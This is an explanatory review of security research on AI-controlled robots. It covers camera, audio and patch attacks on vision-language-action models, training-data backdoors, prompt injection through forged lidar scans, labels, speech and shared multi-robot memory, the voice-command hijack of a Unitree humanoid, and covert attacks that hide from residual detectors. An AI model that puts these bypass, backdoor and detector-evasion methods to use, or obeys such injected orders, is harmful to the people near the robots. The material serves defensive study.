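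The researchers first simulated these effects in LIBERO on four models. They then attacked a real Franka arm that had two cameras and a microphone. Its task was to pick up a block and put it down elsewhere. The table shows how often two of the models completed their tasks. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA that also uses several cameras and the arm's own position. The simulated figures are averages over the four task groups, with the camera attacks at their strongest setting. Each real result comes from ten trials.

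| Attack | OpenVLA-OFT, simulated | OpenVLA-OFT, real | π0, simulated | π0, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 8 of 10 | 94% | 10 of 10 |
| Blinding laser | 48% | 0 of 10 | 53% | 0 of 10 |
| Projected picture | 93% | 1 of 10 | 91% | 1 of 10 |
| Strips from interference | 96% | 0 of 10 | 93% | 6 of 10 |
| Joined frames | 66% | 0 of 10 | 76% | 0 of 10 |
| Laser stripes | 83% | 0 of 10 | 76% | 3 of 10 |
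| Ultrasound blur | 45% | 0 of 10 | 61% | 1 of 10 |
| Operator drowned out | 62% | 7 of 10 | 18% | 0 of 10 |
| False spoken order | 2% | 0 of 10 | 78% | 9 of 10 |

On the real arm, the attacks made the gripper let go of objects, hit things, grasp the wrong object or move erratically. Ten trials is a small sample, but a drop from eight or ten successes to none is too large to be chance.

Lu and colleagues see "strong alignment" between the simulated and real results. That description fits the microphone attacks but not the camera attacks. In simulation, the interference strips barely affected OpenVLA-OFT, but on the real arm the model failed every time. This may be because the models had learnt the real task from only an hour of demonstrations. The physical signals may also have been stronger than the simulated ones. Testing these models only in simulation would have made them look much safer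 than they were.

The microphone results also show that a VLA can have a high success rate without following its instructions. With no usable instruction, OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.6% of the Object tasks, but only 10.2% of the Goal tasks. Lu and colleagues explain that most LIBERO scenes are paired with a single task, so a model can infer the task from the image. In the Goal group, several tasks share the same scene. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), which tested VLAs on altered scenes and wording, found that changes in wording did less harm than most other changes, and attributes this to models relying on the instruction less than expected. A VLA that withstands a corrupted instruction may therefore be making little use of it.

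OpenVLA-OFT did use the false spoken order, and completed almost nothing after it. Lu and colleagues partly blame the language models inside the OpenVLA family, but π0 also builds on a pretrained model of images and language, so this can't be the whole reason. They also give a more likely reason, which is that OpenVLA-OFT has an added component that strengthens the instruction's influence on what the model extracts from the image. As with physical prompt injection, anyone who can insert an instruction has more power over a robot that follows instructions more closely.

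As a defence, the researchers retrained the models on data in which 30% of the examples contained camera attacks. Under medium-strength blur in simulation, OpenVLA-OFT's average success rose from 68% to 97%, and OpenVLA's from almost zero to 44%. Against joined frames, OpenVLA improved only from 4% to 16%, and it lost about three percentage points on undisturbed tasks. The tests used the same six kinds of attack as the training, although the paper describes the result as robustness to unfamiliar disturbances. It reports no results for the retrained models on the real arm or against the microphone attacks.

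### Disturbing a movement while the model computes it

A laser or a burst of noise damages the image in general. Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, aim at the calculation that produces the action chunk. π0 uses a method called flow matching, which starts with a chunk of random numbers and refines it in ten rounds. In each round, the model computes a direction v and moves the draft chunk A a tenth of a unit along it:

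A(τ + 0.1) = A(τ) + 0.1·v(A(τ), o)

Here τ runs from 0 to 1, and o contains the images, the instruction and the arm's current position. A(1) is the finished chunk. All ten rounds take place before the arm moves.

Earlier attacks targeted the finished chunk or the vision encoder's output. DRIFT targets only the direction v in the first round, using a patch over the gripper covering about 2% of the wrist camera's image. Every later direction depends on the current draft, so an early error continues to affect the result. When Tae and Lee let the patch affect just one early round, the deviation shrank at first and then grew about threefold, even though the remaining rounds used clean images.

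An attack's success rate is the share of normally solvable tasks that the patch made the robot fail. Against π0, DRIFT reached 99.8%, while an attack on the finished chunk reached 13.2% and one on the vision encoder reached 25.3%, even with a patch twice as wide. DRIFT's success rate fell to 77.5% when the patch targeted the first three rounds together. The pixel changes that most disturb early rounds partly conflict with those that most disturb late ones, so a patch designed for several rounds is a compromise.

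In five traced runs, the patched robot closed its gripper after about four movements, compared with about 46 in normal runs. The arm then moved around with its gripper shut, and its closest distance to the bowl averaged 18.6 centimetres.

π0 carried out only five movements from each chunk before it received new images, but this did not help because the patch appeared in every new wrist image too. New images correct an error that came from one bad image, but not if they also contain whatever caused the error.

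A patch optimised on the Spatial tasks also worked on the other three groups, but it hardly transferred between models. Patches made for π0 caused 8.9% of tasks to fail on its successor π0.5, while a random patch of the same size caused 6.5% to fail. Patches made for π0.5 caused 24.7% to fail on π0. An attacker would therefore need the parameters of the robot's model, or very similar ones. The models in the experiment were public, but an owner may train a model further on their own data, and Tae and Lee did not test whether a patch would still work afterwards.

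The experiment ran entirely in simulation, with the patch pasted digitally at a fixed place in the image. Because the wrist camera moves with the gripper, a real sticker on the gripper would stay in roughly the same place in view, but the lighting on it would change. Strong JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, cut the attack's success rate to 2%. When the attacker optimised the patch to account for the compression, the rate rose to 28.7%.

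### How 2 millimetres become 10 centimetres

Anyone watching can see DRIFT's error because the gripper closes on nothing. A much smaller error can also ruin a task if the robot repeats it without looking.

VLA commands often specify a change of position. If xₜ is the gripper's position and uₜ the commanded change, then

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ

Suppose the arm carries out a chunk of 50 movements without using a new image, and each movement contains an extra 2 millimetres to the left. At the end of the chunk, the gripper is

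50 × 2 mm = 100 mm = 10 cm

to the left of where it should be, and it closes beside the bowl. The sensors in the joints give no warning, because the arm has gone exactly where the commands sent it.

The deviations add up because they all point the same way. If each were equally likely to go left or right, the final error would typically be about 2 × √50, or 14 millimetres. If each command gave a position on the table instead of a change, a 2-millimetre error in every command would leave the gripper only 2 millimetres off at the end.

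Feedback limits the error even when the deviation continues. Let K be the number of movements between two looks, δ the deviation in each movement, and c the fraction of the visible error that the model corrects after each look. Over many looks, the largest error levels off at

Kδ/c

If the robot looks every five movements and corrects half of the error each time, the error stays below 20 millimetres. If it looks after every movement instead, the error stays below 4 millimetres. To cancel the error almost completely, the robot has to look often and correct nearly all of the error it sees.

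Feedback can correct the movement only if the camera shows that the gripper is off course, the model steers it back, and enough of the approach remains to make the correction. Feedback comes too late if the gripper has already knocked the bowl off the table.

SilentDrift, an attack by Xu and colleagues, prevents the model from steering back. It plants a backdoor through one altered demonstration per task, or 2% of the training data. In that demonstration, a small coloured mark appears when the gripper comes within 15 centimetres of its target, and the movement bends away. The model learns to drift whenever it sees the mark, so a new image that contains the mark makes it drift further.

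In LIBERO, the mark made π0 fail 92.7% of the tasks it could otherwise do, and VLA-Adapter, a much smaller model, fail 93.2%. Without the mark, both performed almost as well as models trained on clean data. The attacker must add training data but does not need to know the model. The same altered data worked on both models, but Xu and colleagues trained each one on it, so the result does not show that the attack transfers to a model trained without that data. They did not test the attack on a real robot arm.

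The other tests fit the arithmetic. The attack was substantially more successful when the model made four movements per look instead of one, but increasing the number further added less. When the mark appeared only 5 centimetres from the target, too little of the approach remained for the drift to build up.

The drift also starts gently, so a program that looks for sudden jerks should not notice it. Xu and colleagues support this with the mathematics of the curve and pictures of the motion. But their formula adds the curve to each change of position, so the extra movement is largest when the drift period ends. If the arm is still moving then, the drift stops abruptly, and a jerk detector might catch it.

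*FlowHijack* (2026) also plants a backdoor during training, but it targets the directions a flow-matching model computes. The attack succeeded in up to 100% of trials, with little loss of performance on normal tasks.

### Making the robot stop

All these attacks except the false spoken order rely on making the robot move wrongly. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) try to make the robot do nothing. They change each pixel of an image by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels so that the model outputs the token that ends a movement or stands for no movement.

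The attacker does not know what instruction the robot will receive, and an image optimised for one wording froze OpenVLA in only 17.0% of cases. FreezeVLA therefore starts with 20 instructions and replaces words with synonyms to find wordings that still make the robot move. It then adjusts the image until the model freezes under those as well, and repeats the process. This method froze OpenVLA in 95.4% of cases, SpatialVLA in 73.3% and π0 in 59.8%.

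The results transfer across instructions, but the researchers designed the images for each model with full access to it and did not test transfer between models. They altered digital images from LIBERO and did not use a real robot. Their description of π0 also mentions a token that ends a movement. This suggests a token-based version rather than the flow-matching version in DRIFT, so the two studies' success rates may be for different models.

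FreezeVLA argues that an attack that freezes a robot lasts longer than one that makes it move wrongly. When the arm moves, its camera view shifts and the calculated pixel changes no longer fit the image, whereas a frozen arm keeps the same view, so the attack continues to work. This is reasonable, though people and objects may still move through the scene. DRIFT makes an attack last in another way, using a patch that travels with the wrist camera. FreezeVLA's success rate counts the images that caused a freeze, so it doesn't show how long a robot would remain still.

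Stopping is often the safest thing a robot can do, and many protective systems deliberately cause it. But it is dangerous in the middle of some tasks, such as when a car stops in fast traffic or a surgical robot stops during an operation. It is also harder to notice than a dangerous movement, because a frozen robot looks like one that has finished its task. A safety filter that blocks dangerous movements can't prevent a stop, because there is no movement to block.

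The false spoken order in *Phantom Menace* had the same aim and needed no access to the model. On the real arm, it made OpenVLA-OFT fail all ten trials but made π0 fail only one.

### Harder to inspect, easier to train as a whole

To find out why a VLA failed, an engineer needs access to the model's internals. Tae and Lee examined attention, the weights that determine how strongly each word draws on each part of the image. Without the patch, 1.7% of the attention from the word "bowl" to the wrist image went to the area where the patch would go. With the patch, 28–33% did. This increase is a useful clue, but it comes from one task, and the researchers already knew where the patch was.

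Ordinary performance tests don't fill the gap. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) compared seven VLAs under accidental disturbances such as delayed movements and distracting objects. Two of them, CogACT and AVA-VLA, completed 94.0% and 95.0% of undisturbed tasks. Under disturbance, CogACT completed 58.3% and AVA-VLA 49.7%, a difference that a buyer could not have predicted from the undisturbed scores.

The case for single models is that developers can train every step from image to movement together. In a modular robot, a better detector will still make some mistakes, and retraining it does not teach the planner how to handle them. Joint training adjusts the whole model according to whether the final movement was right. A single model can also use details in the raw image that a detector would discard. The gains from retraining in *Phantom Menace* fit this argument.

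*RobustVLA* (2025) adds that such training has to cover more than camera images. It tested 17 disturbances of the images, instructions, movements and surroundings, and found that models hardened only against disturbed images did not become more robust to the other kinds. Models whose computed movements had a smaller worst-case error also completed more tasks when something disturbed the movements themselves (53.3% instead of 44.5%).

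But resistance to accidents doesn't reliably predict resistance to attack. A random patch made π0 fail only 3.7% of the tasks it could normally do, while DRIFT's patch of the same size made it fail nearly all of them. None of these studies tested a modular robot on the same tasks and attacks, so they don't show which design is safer. Much depends on whether developers can foresee the disturbance and train a VLA against it. If an attacker chooses the disturbance after training ends, being able to inspect a modular robot's state estimate matters more.

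## What does an attacker gain from the robot's network and internal messages?

A modular robot's state estimate travels between programs as a message, which makes it easy to inspect but also lets an attacker who can send the same kind of message replace it. The attacker doesn't have to fool the camera or the object detector, because the false information enters the robot downstream of both.

### How ROS 2 carries messages

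Programs in ROS 2 exchange information through named channels called topics. A program publishes its output to a topic, and any program that needs the information subscribes to it. In the warehouse robot, the lidar's driver publishes a scan ten times a second, and the obstacle detector and the mapping program both subscribe. Neither depends on where the scan came from, so an engineer can fit a different lidar without rewriting them.

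ROS 2 usually delivers messages through DDS (Data Distribution Service), a standard that lets programs on the same network find each other automatically. With the default settings, DDS does not check who is publishing. If an attacker's program publishes false scans to the lidar's topic, the obstacle detector receives them along with the genuine ones. The same access would let the attacker send speed commands directly to the motor controller, or forge the wheel readings that would otherwise reveal the altered motion.

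A set of tools called SROS2 adds the missing checks. It gives each program a certificate that proves its identity and a signed list of the topics it may use, and it encrypts messages in transit. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) points out that these measures would block a stranger's scans but that robots commonly run without them. These protections can also fail through wrongly set permissions or weaknesses in DDS itself, according to *From Prompt to Physical Action* (Xie and Wei-Kocsis, 2026). A survey by Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) includes an attack that hides malicious code in a copy of the SROS2 software.

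When these tools work, a subscriber can verify which program sent a message, that the program had permission to send it, and that nobody changed it on the way. The tools don't check whether the message is true. A satellite receiver locked onto a false signal will sign a false position, and a planner will sign an order taken from a notice on a shelf.

### From a forged distance to a movement

Dorzhiev studied what happens when a language model controls the robot and the forged message contains only numbers. The robot was a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled machine common in research. Its range readings reach the motors in six steps:

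1. The lidar driver publishes a scan of 360 distances around the robot.
2. An ordinary program divides the circle into eight sectors and finds the shortest distance in each.
3. The same program describes the result in words, stating which sectors are clear and which have something close.
4. Another program inserts this description into the system prompt, the part of the prompt that normally holds the developer's own instructions.
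5. The language model chooses to go forward, turn left or stop.
6. The program turns that choice into a speed and a rate of turn.

The attacker publishes false scans at the first step but writes no text. Ordinary software, working as designed, then turns the false distances into a sentence in the most trusted part of the prompt.

Dorzhiev tried three false scans, 30 times each, on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A close object in front made the robot turn left, and close objects on all sides made it stop. In the third scan, the front was clear and the other seven sectors were blocked. The robot stopped again, although it could have driven straight ahead. All 90 runs ended as the attacker wanted.

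An attacker who can publish scans on an unprotected robot can usually publish speed commands too, which is a simpler way to take control. Dorzhiev acknowledges this but argues that false scans are harder to detect. A monitor that only allows movements chosen by the language model would allow the movements that false scans cause, and the logs would show a robot responding sensibly to obstacles.

The 100% success rate is weak evidence about the model's judgement. Turning away from an obstacle and stopping when surrounded are correct responses to those scans, and a conventional planner would probably have done the same. Only the third result is a questionable decision. The model had no camera image or other evidence that could have contradicted the scan. The test also had no working lidar, so it doesn't show what happens when true and false scans arrive on the same topic.

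The control runs may be the most worrying. They also used a fabricated scan, which showed nothing nearby, and the robot drove forward. It would presumably have received the same order to move even if a person had been standing in front of it.

A simple program could have caught some of these forgeries. If every distance drops from 3.5 metres to 0.3 between two scans a tenth of a second apart, the surroundings have apparently closed in at 32 metres per second. Distances that stay the same while the wheels turn are also suspicious. *SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem* recommends validating sensor data in general before any planning occurs. An adaptive attacker could make the false obstacles approach gradually and adjust their distances to match the robot's motion, but would need to know how the robot was moving.

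### The text and speech channels, and a filter

RIPA's other two channels carry words. The attacker uses a label or a voice to tell the robot to go to a different zone from the one it was assigned. Dorzhiev first tested three kinds of wording on five models, with 100 runs for each combination. The table shows how often the robot went to the attacker's zone.

| Model | Plain order to disregard the task | Imitation of a system message | Imitation of formatting marks |
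|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99% | 93% | 61% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two of the smaller models always resisted the plain order but never the disguised ones. Dorzhiev suspects that their training taught them to recognise typical override phrases rather than to distinguish the operator's words from other text. The 61% is probably too low, because 15 of those 100 runs timed out and were counted as failed attacks. Of the runs that produced an answer, 72% went to the attacker's zone.

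The study tested the visual channel by running text-recognition software on five computer-generated images, one of them blurred. The software preserved the wording of each attack, but the study does not separately report how often the robot then obeyed.

In the speech channel, a synthetic voice read each message aloud and a speech-recognition program transcribed it. DeepSeek followed the two simpler messages in all 30 runs and the third in 29, with one timeout. The transcription had destroyed the third message's formatting marks, so the model evidently didn't need them. But each message had only one recording and one transcript, so the runs repeatedly tested the same three transcripts and don't measure how well the attack would work in a noisy room.

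Dorzhiev's proposed filter has two stages. Fixed rules check for suspicious words and formatting, and block any message that names both zones. A second language model decides whether to let other suspicious messages through. The filter stopped all the known attacks and none of 20 harmless commands. The attacker succeeded in 58 of 570 trials (10.2%) using 19 disguised messages, each tried 30 times.

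All 58 successes behind that average came from two of the messages. One used synonyms missing from the word list, and the other broke its words up into letters. Three more messages passed the filter, but the robot's own model didn't follow them. The fixed rules flagged none of the messages that got through, so the second model never checked them.

The rule about naming both zones accounted for much of the defense's effect, but it would also block a legitimate instruction to carry something from one zone to the other. The 20 harmless commands each named only one zone, so the test could not detect this problem.

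The filter does not inspect the range channel. Extending it there would achieve little, because a working lidar might also report "obstacle in front". To reject that message, the robot needs evidence about whether the obstacle is there.

### Why a backdoor in a command travels further than one in a sentence

Xie and Wei-Kocsis, at Purdue University, instead plant a backdoor in the language model. As in *MuTRAP*, the backdoor is in an adapter, a small trained addition to the model. An ordinary phrase in the operator's request makes the robot turn left, whatever the operator asked for.

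The first of the attack's two versions taught the model to write the wrong instruction in plain words. The robot's software then prompted the model again to produce a structured command, a short list of numbers for speed, turning and duration. The trigger changed the plain-language instruction, but the second prompt usually produced the command the operator had asked for. The study gives no success rate for this version and reports only that the attack did not reliably change the robot's movement.

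In the second version, the trigger led directly to the wrong structured command. Across four models, the robot turned left in response to about 83% of triggered requests. It still handled over 93% of ordinary requests correctly, and commands took less than a second, as before. The researchers ran the system in a simple simulator and on a small physical robot car.

The structured version succeeds because the corrupted output passes through few checks before it reaches the motors. The program that reads the command checks its format, and a left turn is correctly formatted. SROS2 would also allow the message, because it comes from the genuine planner on a topic the planner is permitted to use.

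Xie and Wei-Kocsis conclude that a backdoor must match the command format to cause movement, but this is probably too general. In their robot, the later prompt evidently still drew on the operator's request, so that stage could correct the backdoor's output. If a robot passed on only the model's sentence, the next program would have nothing to check it against. A backdoor's success depends on how many later stages can still compare the output with something the attacker hasn't changed.

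Their defence restores such a comparison by having a second language model check the proposed command against the original request and block it if the two disagree. This cut the attack's success rate from 83% to about 20%, with little effect on normal requests, but raised the response time to 8 or 9 seconds. An order to stop would be delayed just as long, and the warehouse robot travels 12 metres in 8 seconds. The check was also easy, because turning left plainly contradicts an order to go forward. If the operator had only asked the robot to find its own way, a left turn would not have contradicted the request.

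The attack poisoned about 300 of 800 training examples. Anyone who inspected the data could easily find them, but a developer who downloads a finished adapter may never see the data.

### A humanoid that took a spoken command

In December 2025, researchers from DARKNAVY, a security firm based in Singapore and Shanghai, demonstrated a longer attack at GEEKCon, a hacking contest in Shanghai. They took control of a humanoid robot from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree by speaking a command to it, then used it against a second robot.

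The summary of Qu, Xu and Xiao's conference talk, *Skynet Starter Kit*, describes in general terms how they attacked a robot through its AI agent, a language model that can call other programs. One spoken or written sentence got past the model's restrictions, and the researchers used the agent to run their own commands with root privileges, which allow a user to change anything on the computer. They could then open the camera feed and use the loudspeaker. Combined with a flaw in the manufacturer's cloud service, the method could reach any Unitree G1 humanoid connected to the internet.

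After compromising the robot's computer, the attacker can take control of its body. DARKNAVY's Xuangan Xiao explains in Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* that the attacker bypasses the official remote control and activates the motors directly. In a demonstration for Yicai's reporter, a humanoid stopped responding to its controller after about a minute, then rushed at the reporter swinging its fist. An owner relying on the remote control could not have stopped it.

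OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* reports that the first robot infected the second, which was offline, over a short-range wireless link. The talk summary describes flaws in the robots' Bluetooth and other radio links but doesn't mention this step, so the evidence for the spread is weaker than for the spoken takeover. The spread is still plausible because disconnecting a robot from the internet does not switch off its Bluetooth receiver.

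This attack crosses several layers. It starts with speech, uses the agent to take control of the computer, and then reaches the motors and another robot's radio. Better safety training for the model might have prevented the first step. But going from speech to full control also depended on the agent having access to commands with root privileges. If the agent could only request a few approved movements, the same sentence might have caused no more than an unwanted gesture, such as a wave at the wrong person.

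### Taking over a robot without fooling its AI

An earlier attack on Unitree robots did not depend on an AI error. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw called UniPwn in the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. Owners use Bluetooth to set up the robots' Wi-Fi. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an attacker could insert a command into the Wi-Fi settings, and the robot would later run it with root privileges.

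The fault resembles prompt injection but is easier to fix. A programmer can eliminate it by making the script treat a network name only as a name, but nobody has an equally dependable fix for a language model.

Makris and Finisterre also warned that an infected robot could look for others within Bluetooth range and take them over without human help, as reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. If each infected robot took over one more every minute, a single infected robot could compromise a fleet of 64 in six minutes. That assumes the robots are all within range and share the flaw, which is likely in a warehouse that buys one model.

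The flaw was still in the firmware on 20 September 2025. According to PC Gamer's *Horrible news exploit found in humanoid robots*, the people who found it complained that Unitree had shown no meaningful interest in fixing it, although one of them also said they were working with the company. It is unclear whether Unitree later fixed this flaw.

A year later, on 27 August 2026, a researcher named Laflamme disclosed two similar ways to gain root control of the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid sold for research and teaching. One again went through Wi-Fi set-up over Bluetooth and needed no pairing or password, according to *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an entry by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The other started from the local network. Another INCIBE entry describes an unprotected bridge to the robot's internal DDS messages, through which an outsider could publish control messages.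 Dorzhiev's assumption that an attacker might publish on a robot's internal topics is therefore realistic for at least one commercial humanoid.

Unitree fixed a related flaw in its cloud service in July 2026, which stopped attackers from using it to reach other people's robots. But The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* reports that nobody had confirmed a firmware version that fixes the two newer flaws. Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* reports that an attacker could also use a compromised G1 to attack others nearby.

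### When one prompt controls several robots

In these attacks, a compromised robot spreads the fault by breaking into another one. Cooperating robots can also spread a false instruction even when every program and message is genuine. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) tested this with LLaMAR, a system in which one language model plans for a whole team. Three simulated robots had to put food in a kitchen fridge. The researchers added a false contamination notice to one robot's observations, with an instruction to break a mug and an egg.

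With two robots, a notice that appeared only in Alice's observations made Bob carry out at least part of the attack in all five runs. The model receives both robots' observations in one prompt and chooses an action for each, so text that Alice sees can lead it to assign harmful actions to Bob. Alice averaged 0.6 harmful attempts per run and Bob averaged 2.0. In three of the five runs, the team also finished its real task, so a monitor that checked only whether the food was in the fridge would not have detected the attack. A monitor that watched for harmful actions would have attributed most of them to Bob.

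When the notice was in Bob's observations instead, Alice never joined in. In a team of three, Alice's notice affected Bob and Charlie in three of five runs each, but Charlie's affected nobody else. Nagaraja and colleagues argue that this is due to the order of the prompt, because the model chooses Alice's action before it reaches Bob's notice.

That explanation can't be right as stated, because a language model receives the complete prompt before it writes its first action. The model may tend to give more work to robots listed later. This would fit the finding that Bob still made three times as many harmful attempts as Alice when both robots had the notice. Changing the order of the observations and the order of the actions separately could settle the question. Until then, the researchers' advice to list the least trusted robot last is based only on results from one model in one kitchen.

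The proposed defence gives each robot its own call to the model, containing only that robot's observations. In a repeat of the test with Alice's notice, Bob joined in during three of five runs with the shared call and none of the five with separate calls. With so few runs, zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 45%. Alice still followed the notice, so the team completed half of the attacker's goals, down from 90%.

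The separate calls also left two routes open, through the memory and the planner that the robots shared. In three of the five runs, the planner put the harmful job on Bob's list, but Bob ignored it because it conflicted with his task of filling the fridge. The researchers then wrote a notice that presented the damage as a way to protect the food. Alice's account of the notice entered the shared memory in all five runs, and in four of them Bob's stated reasoning began to mention the contamination. Bob broke the egg in only one run, after finishing the real task.

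The shared memory made this possible because it recorded what Alice read in a notice as a fact about the kitchen. It would be safer to record that Alice had read a notice claiming the food was contaminated, so that another robot could look for other evidence before acting. The researchers didn't test this, and they inserted the notice as text, so the experiment also left out the camera.

### False reports between vehicles

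Vehicles can share what they see in a similar way. Suppose a parked lorry hides part of the road from a car, and an oncoming vehicle reports a pedestrian behind the lorry. The report may let the car slow down before its own sensors could detect the pedestrian. But the sender may have invented the pedestrian or passed on a detector's mistake. A valid signature identifies the vehicle that sent the report but doesn't rule out either problem.

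The car can check a reported position if its own sensors can see it. A lidar beam that passes through that position and hits a wall behind it is good evidence that nobody is standing there. The car has no such evidence for the area behind the lorry, where a shared report is most useful, so it needs another observer with a different view to check the report.

A small calculation shows how much a second observer can add. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a pedestrian is behind the lorry. An honest vehicle reports a real pedestrian 95% of the time and a nonexistent one 0.1% of the time. Two vehicles in a hundred are dishonest and always report a pedestrian. The chance of receiving a report is then 95.1% if the pedestrian is there and 2.1% if not, so after one report the probability that the pedestrian exists is

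(0.01 × 0.951)/(0.01 × 0.951 + 0.99 × 0.021) ≈ 31%

If every vehicle were honest, one report would raise the probability to 91%. With the dishonest vehicles included, one report raises it to 31%, and a second independent report raises it to about 95%. But if the same attacker controls both senders, or the second vehicle only repeats what it heard from the first, the probability stays at 31%. The car therefore has to count independent observations, which may be fewer than the messages it receives.

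The right response also depends on what the message claims. At 31%, slowing down is sensible, because a needless delay does much less harm than hitting someone. A message that the road behind the lorry is clear deserves more suspicion, because believing it when it is false could cause a collision. The car could let unconfirmed reports add hazards to its state estimate but never remove them. An attacker could still exploit this rule by reporting pedestrians who don't exist to slow traffic, and a car that brakes hard for each one may be hit from behind.

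## Can an attacker who controls both sensors and actuators hide the damage?

An attacker who only forges speed commands leaves evidence, because the robot's sensors record where it went. A monitoring program can compare the readings with the commands and raise an alarm if they don't match. But an attacker who can also alter the readings may be able to make them match while the robot goes somewhere else.

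### How a residual detector works

A residual detector uses a model of the machine to predict the next sensor reading from the last reading and the latest command. The residual is the difference between the actual reading and the prediction.

Suppose the warehouse robot is driving down an aisle. Let xₜ be its sideways distance from the centre line in centimetres, yₜ the reading of that distance, and uₜ the sideways correction that the controller commands. The robot moves according to

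xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ

and the residual is

rₜ₊₁ = yₜ₊₁ − (yₜ + uₜ)

In normal driving, the residual stays close to zero. It is never exactly zero because of sensor noise, wheel slip and errors in the model, so the detector needs a threshold.

Now suppose an attacker adds aₜ to each command and sₜ to each reading. Substituting these into the equations gives

rₜ₊₁ = aₜ + (sₜ₊₁ − sₜ)

The two terms cancel if the attacker lowers s by exactly aₜ at every step. With an extra 0.1 centimetres per step, the robot is 5 centimetres off the centre line after 50 steps, or five seconds. By then the attacker is subtracting 5 centimetres from the reading, so the robot appears to be on the line. The controller receives only that reading, so it does not steer back.

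### The general result

*A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems* (Smith, 2011) showed that this works for a much larger class of machines. It assumes that the attacker can read and add to both the commands and the measurements, and has a model of how the machine responds to commands. It also assumes that the machine is linear, meaning that the effects of separate inputs add up, and that the way it responds to inputs doesn't change over time.

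A linear machine follows

xₜ₊₁ = A·xₜ + B·uₜ and yₜ = C·xₜ

Here x is a list of everything that describes the machine's condition, such as its position and speed. The matrix A describes how that condition develops by itself, B how commands change it, and C what the sensors report. Let eₜ be the difference that the attacker's added commands make to the machine's condition. Because effects add up, e follows the same equation:

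eₜ₊₁ = A·eₜ + B·aₜ, starting from e₀ = 0

The sensors would now report C·xₜ + C·eₜ. The attacker calculates C·eₜ from the added commands and subtracts it, which leaves C·xₜ, the reading the controller would have received without an attack. The controller therefore issues the same commands, and the residual does not change. Gusts of wind and sensor noise still show up in the readings, because the attacker removes only the attack's effect. The attacker does not need to know how the controller or the detector works.

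*A Variational Autoencoder Framework for Robust, Physics-Informed Cyberattack Recognition* (2023) gives C·B·aₜ as the quantity an attacker must subtract for one added command. If earlier commands still affect the machine, the attacker must also subtract their remaining effects. A machine's position retains the effects of all earlier commands, so the correction in the aisle grows to 5 centimetres.

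Smith tested the attack in a simulation of two irrigation canals, in which a controller opens and closes sluice gates over a network. After 50 minutes, the attacker lowered the water in one canal from 64 to 54 centimetres while the controller's reading stayed at 64. When the target later rose to 94 centimetres, the true level rose to 84. The largest visible trace was a ten-minute deviation of 3 centimetres in the other canal's reading. The equations predict no trace, so the simulation must have departed from their assumptions. Smith argues that noise and small changes in flow would hide such a deviation, although the simulation contained no sensor noise.

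An imperfect model also leaves a trace. If P is the machine's true response to commands, Π the attacker's model of it and ν the added commands, then the reading contains a leftover of

(P − Π)ν

If the robot moves 2% further than the attacker's model predicts, it ends up 5.1 centimetres off the line. The attacker subtracts the predicted 5 centimetres from the sensor reading, which leaves an error of 1 millimetre. Smith considers the attack workable if the model's error is smaller than the error the controller was designed to tolerate. That condition keeps the control loop stable, but a sensitive detector might still pick up the remaining error.

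The attacker may not need a model of the system in advance. In *Covert Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, De Sá, Carmo and Machado (2016) simulated a two-stage attack. The first stage gathered information to identify how the system behaved, and the second used the resulting model to covertly degrade the system's performance.

### Taking away half of the access

The controller determines how much the attacker loses by having access to only the sensors or only the actuators. Suppose the warehouse robot's controller corrects half of the reported offset at each step, and the attacker still works in steps of 0.1 centimetres.

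| What the attacker alters | True offset after 50 steps | Reported offset | Size of residual at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands and readings | 5 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Commands only | 0.2 cm | 0.2 cm | 0.1 cm |
| Readings only | 4.8 cm | −0.2 cm | 0.1 cm |

An attacker who can add to the actuator commands but has no sensor access achieves very little, because the controller measures the resulting offset and corrects it. A larger added command would push the robot further but also produce a larger residual. The attacker could still do harm with one violent movement, before the detector and controller have time to respond.

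A more patient attacker could use a model of the machine to choose commands that move its parts without changing the sensor readings. This is called a zero-dynamics attack. Suppose a gripper rides on two stacked sliding rails, and the only sensor measures the gripper's distance from the base. If one rail moves forward while the other moves back by the same amount, the reading stays constant until a rail reaches its end stop. A sensor on either rail would reveal the movement.

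Losing access to the actuators weakens the attack much less. The controller itself pushes the robot almost 5 centimetres off the line, because it is correcting an error that exists only in the false sensor reading. A car with a spoofed satellite position leaves its lane in the same way. But the commands don't explain the changes in the false reading, so there is a residual of 0.1 centimetres at every step. The attack stays hidden only if the detector tolerates a residual of that size.

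*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) classifies such attacks by what the attacker knows about the system and what they can read and alter in it. A covert attacker needs extensive knowledge of the system and extensive access to both read and alter its signals. A replay attacker records normal readings and plays them back later, which requires access to the signals but no model of the system. These weaker attacks also work outside simulations. *Attack models and scenarios for networked control systems* illustrates replay, zero-dynamics and bias injection (adding a false offset) on a physical process with four water tanks and a wireless controller.

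### Staying below the threshold

A detector can add up small residuals over time instead of checking each one separately. Suppose it ignores the first 0.05 centimetres of each residual, adds up the rest, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds 1 centimetre. The readings-only attack triggers an alarm at step 21, when the robot is about 2 centimetres off the line. If the attacker halves the increment to 0.05 centimetres per step, the total never rises. The robot still ends up 5 centimetres off the line, but it takes about ten seconds instead of five.

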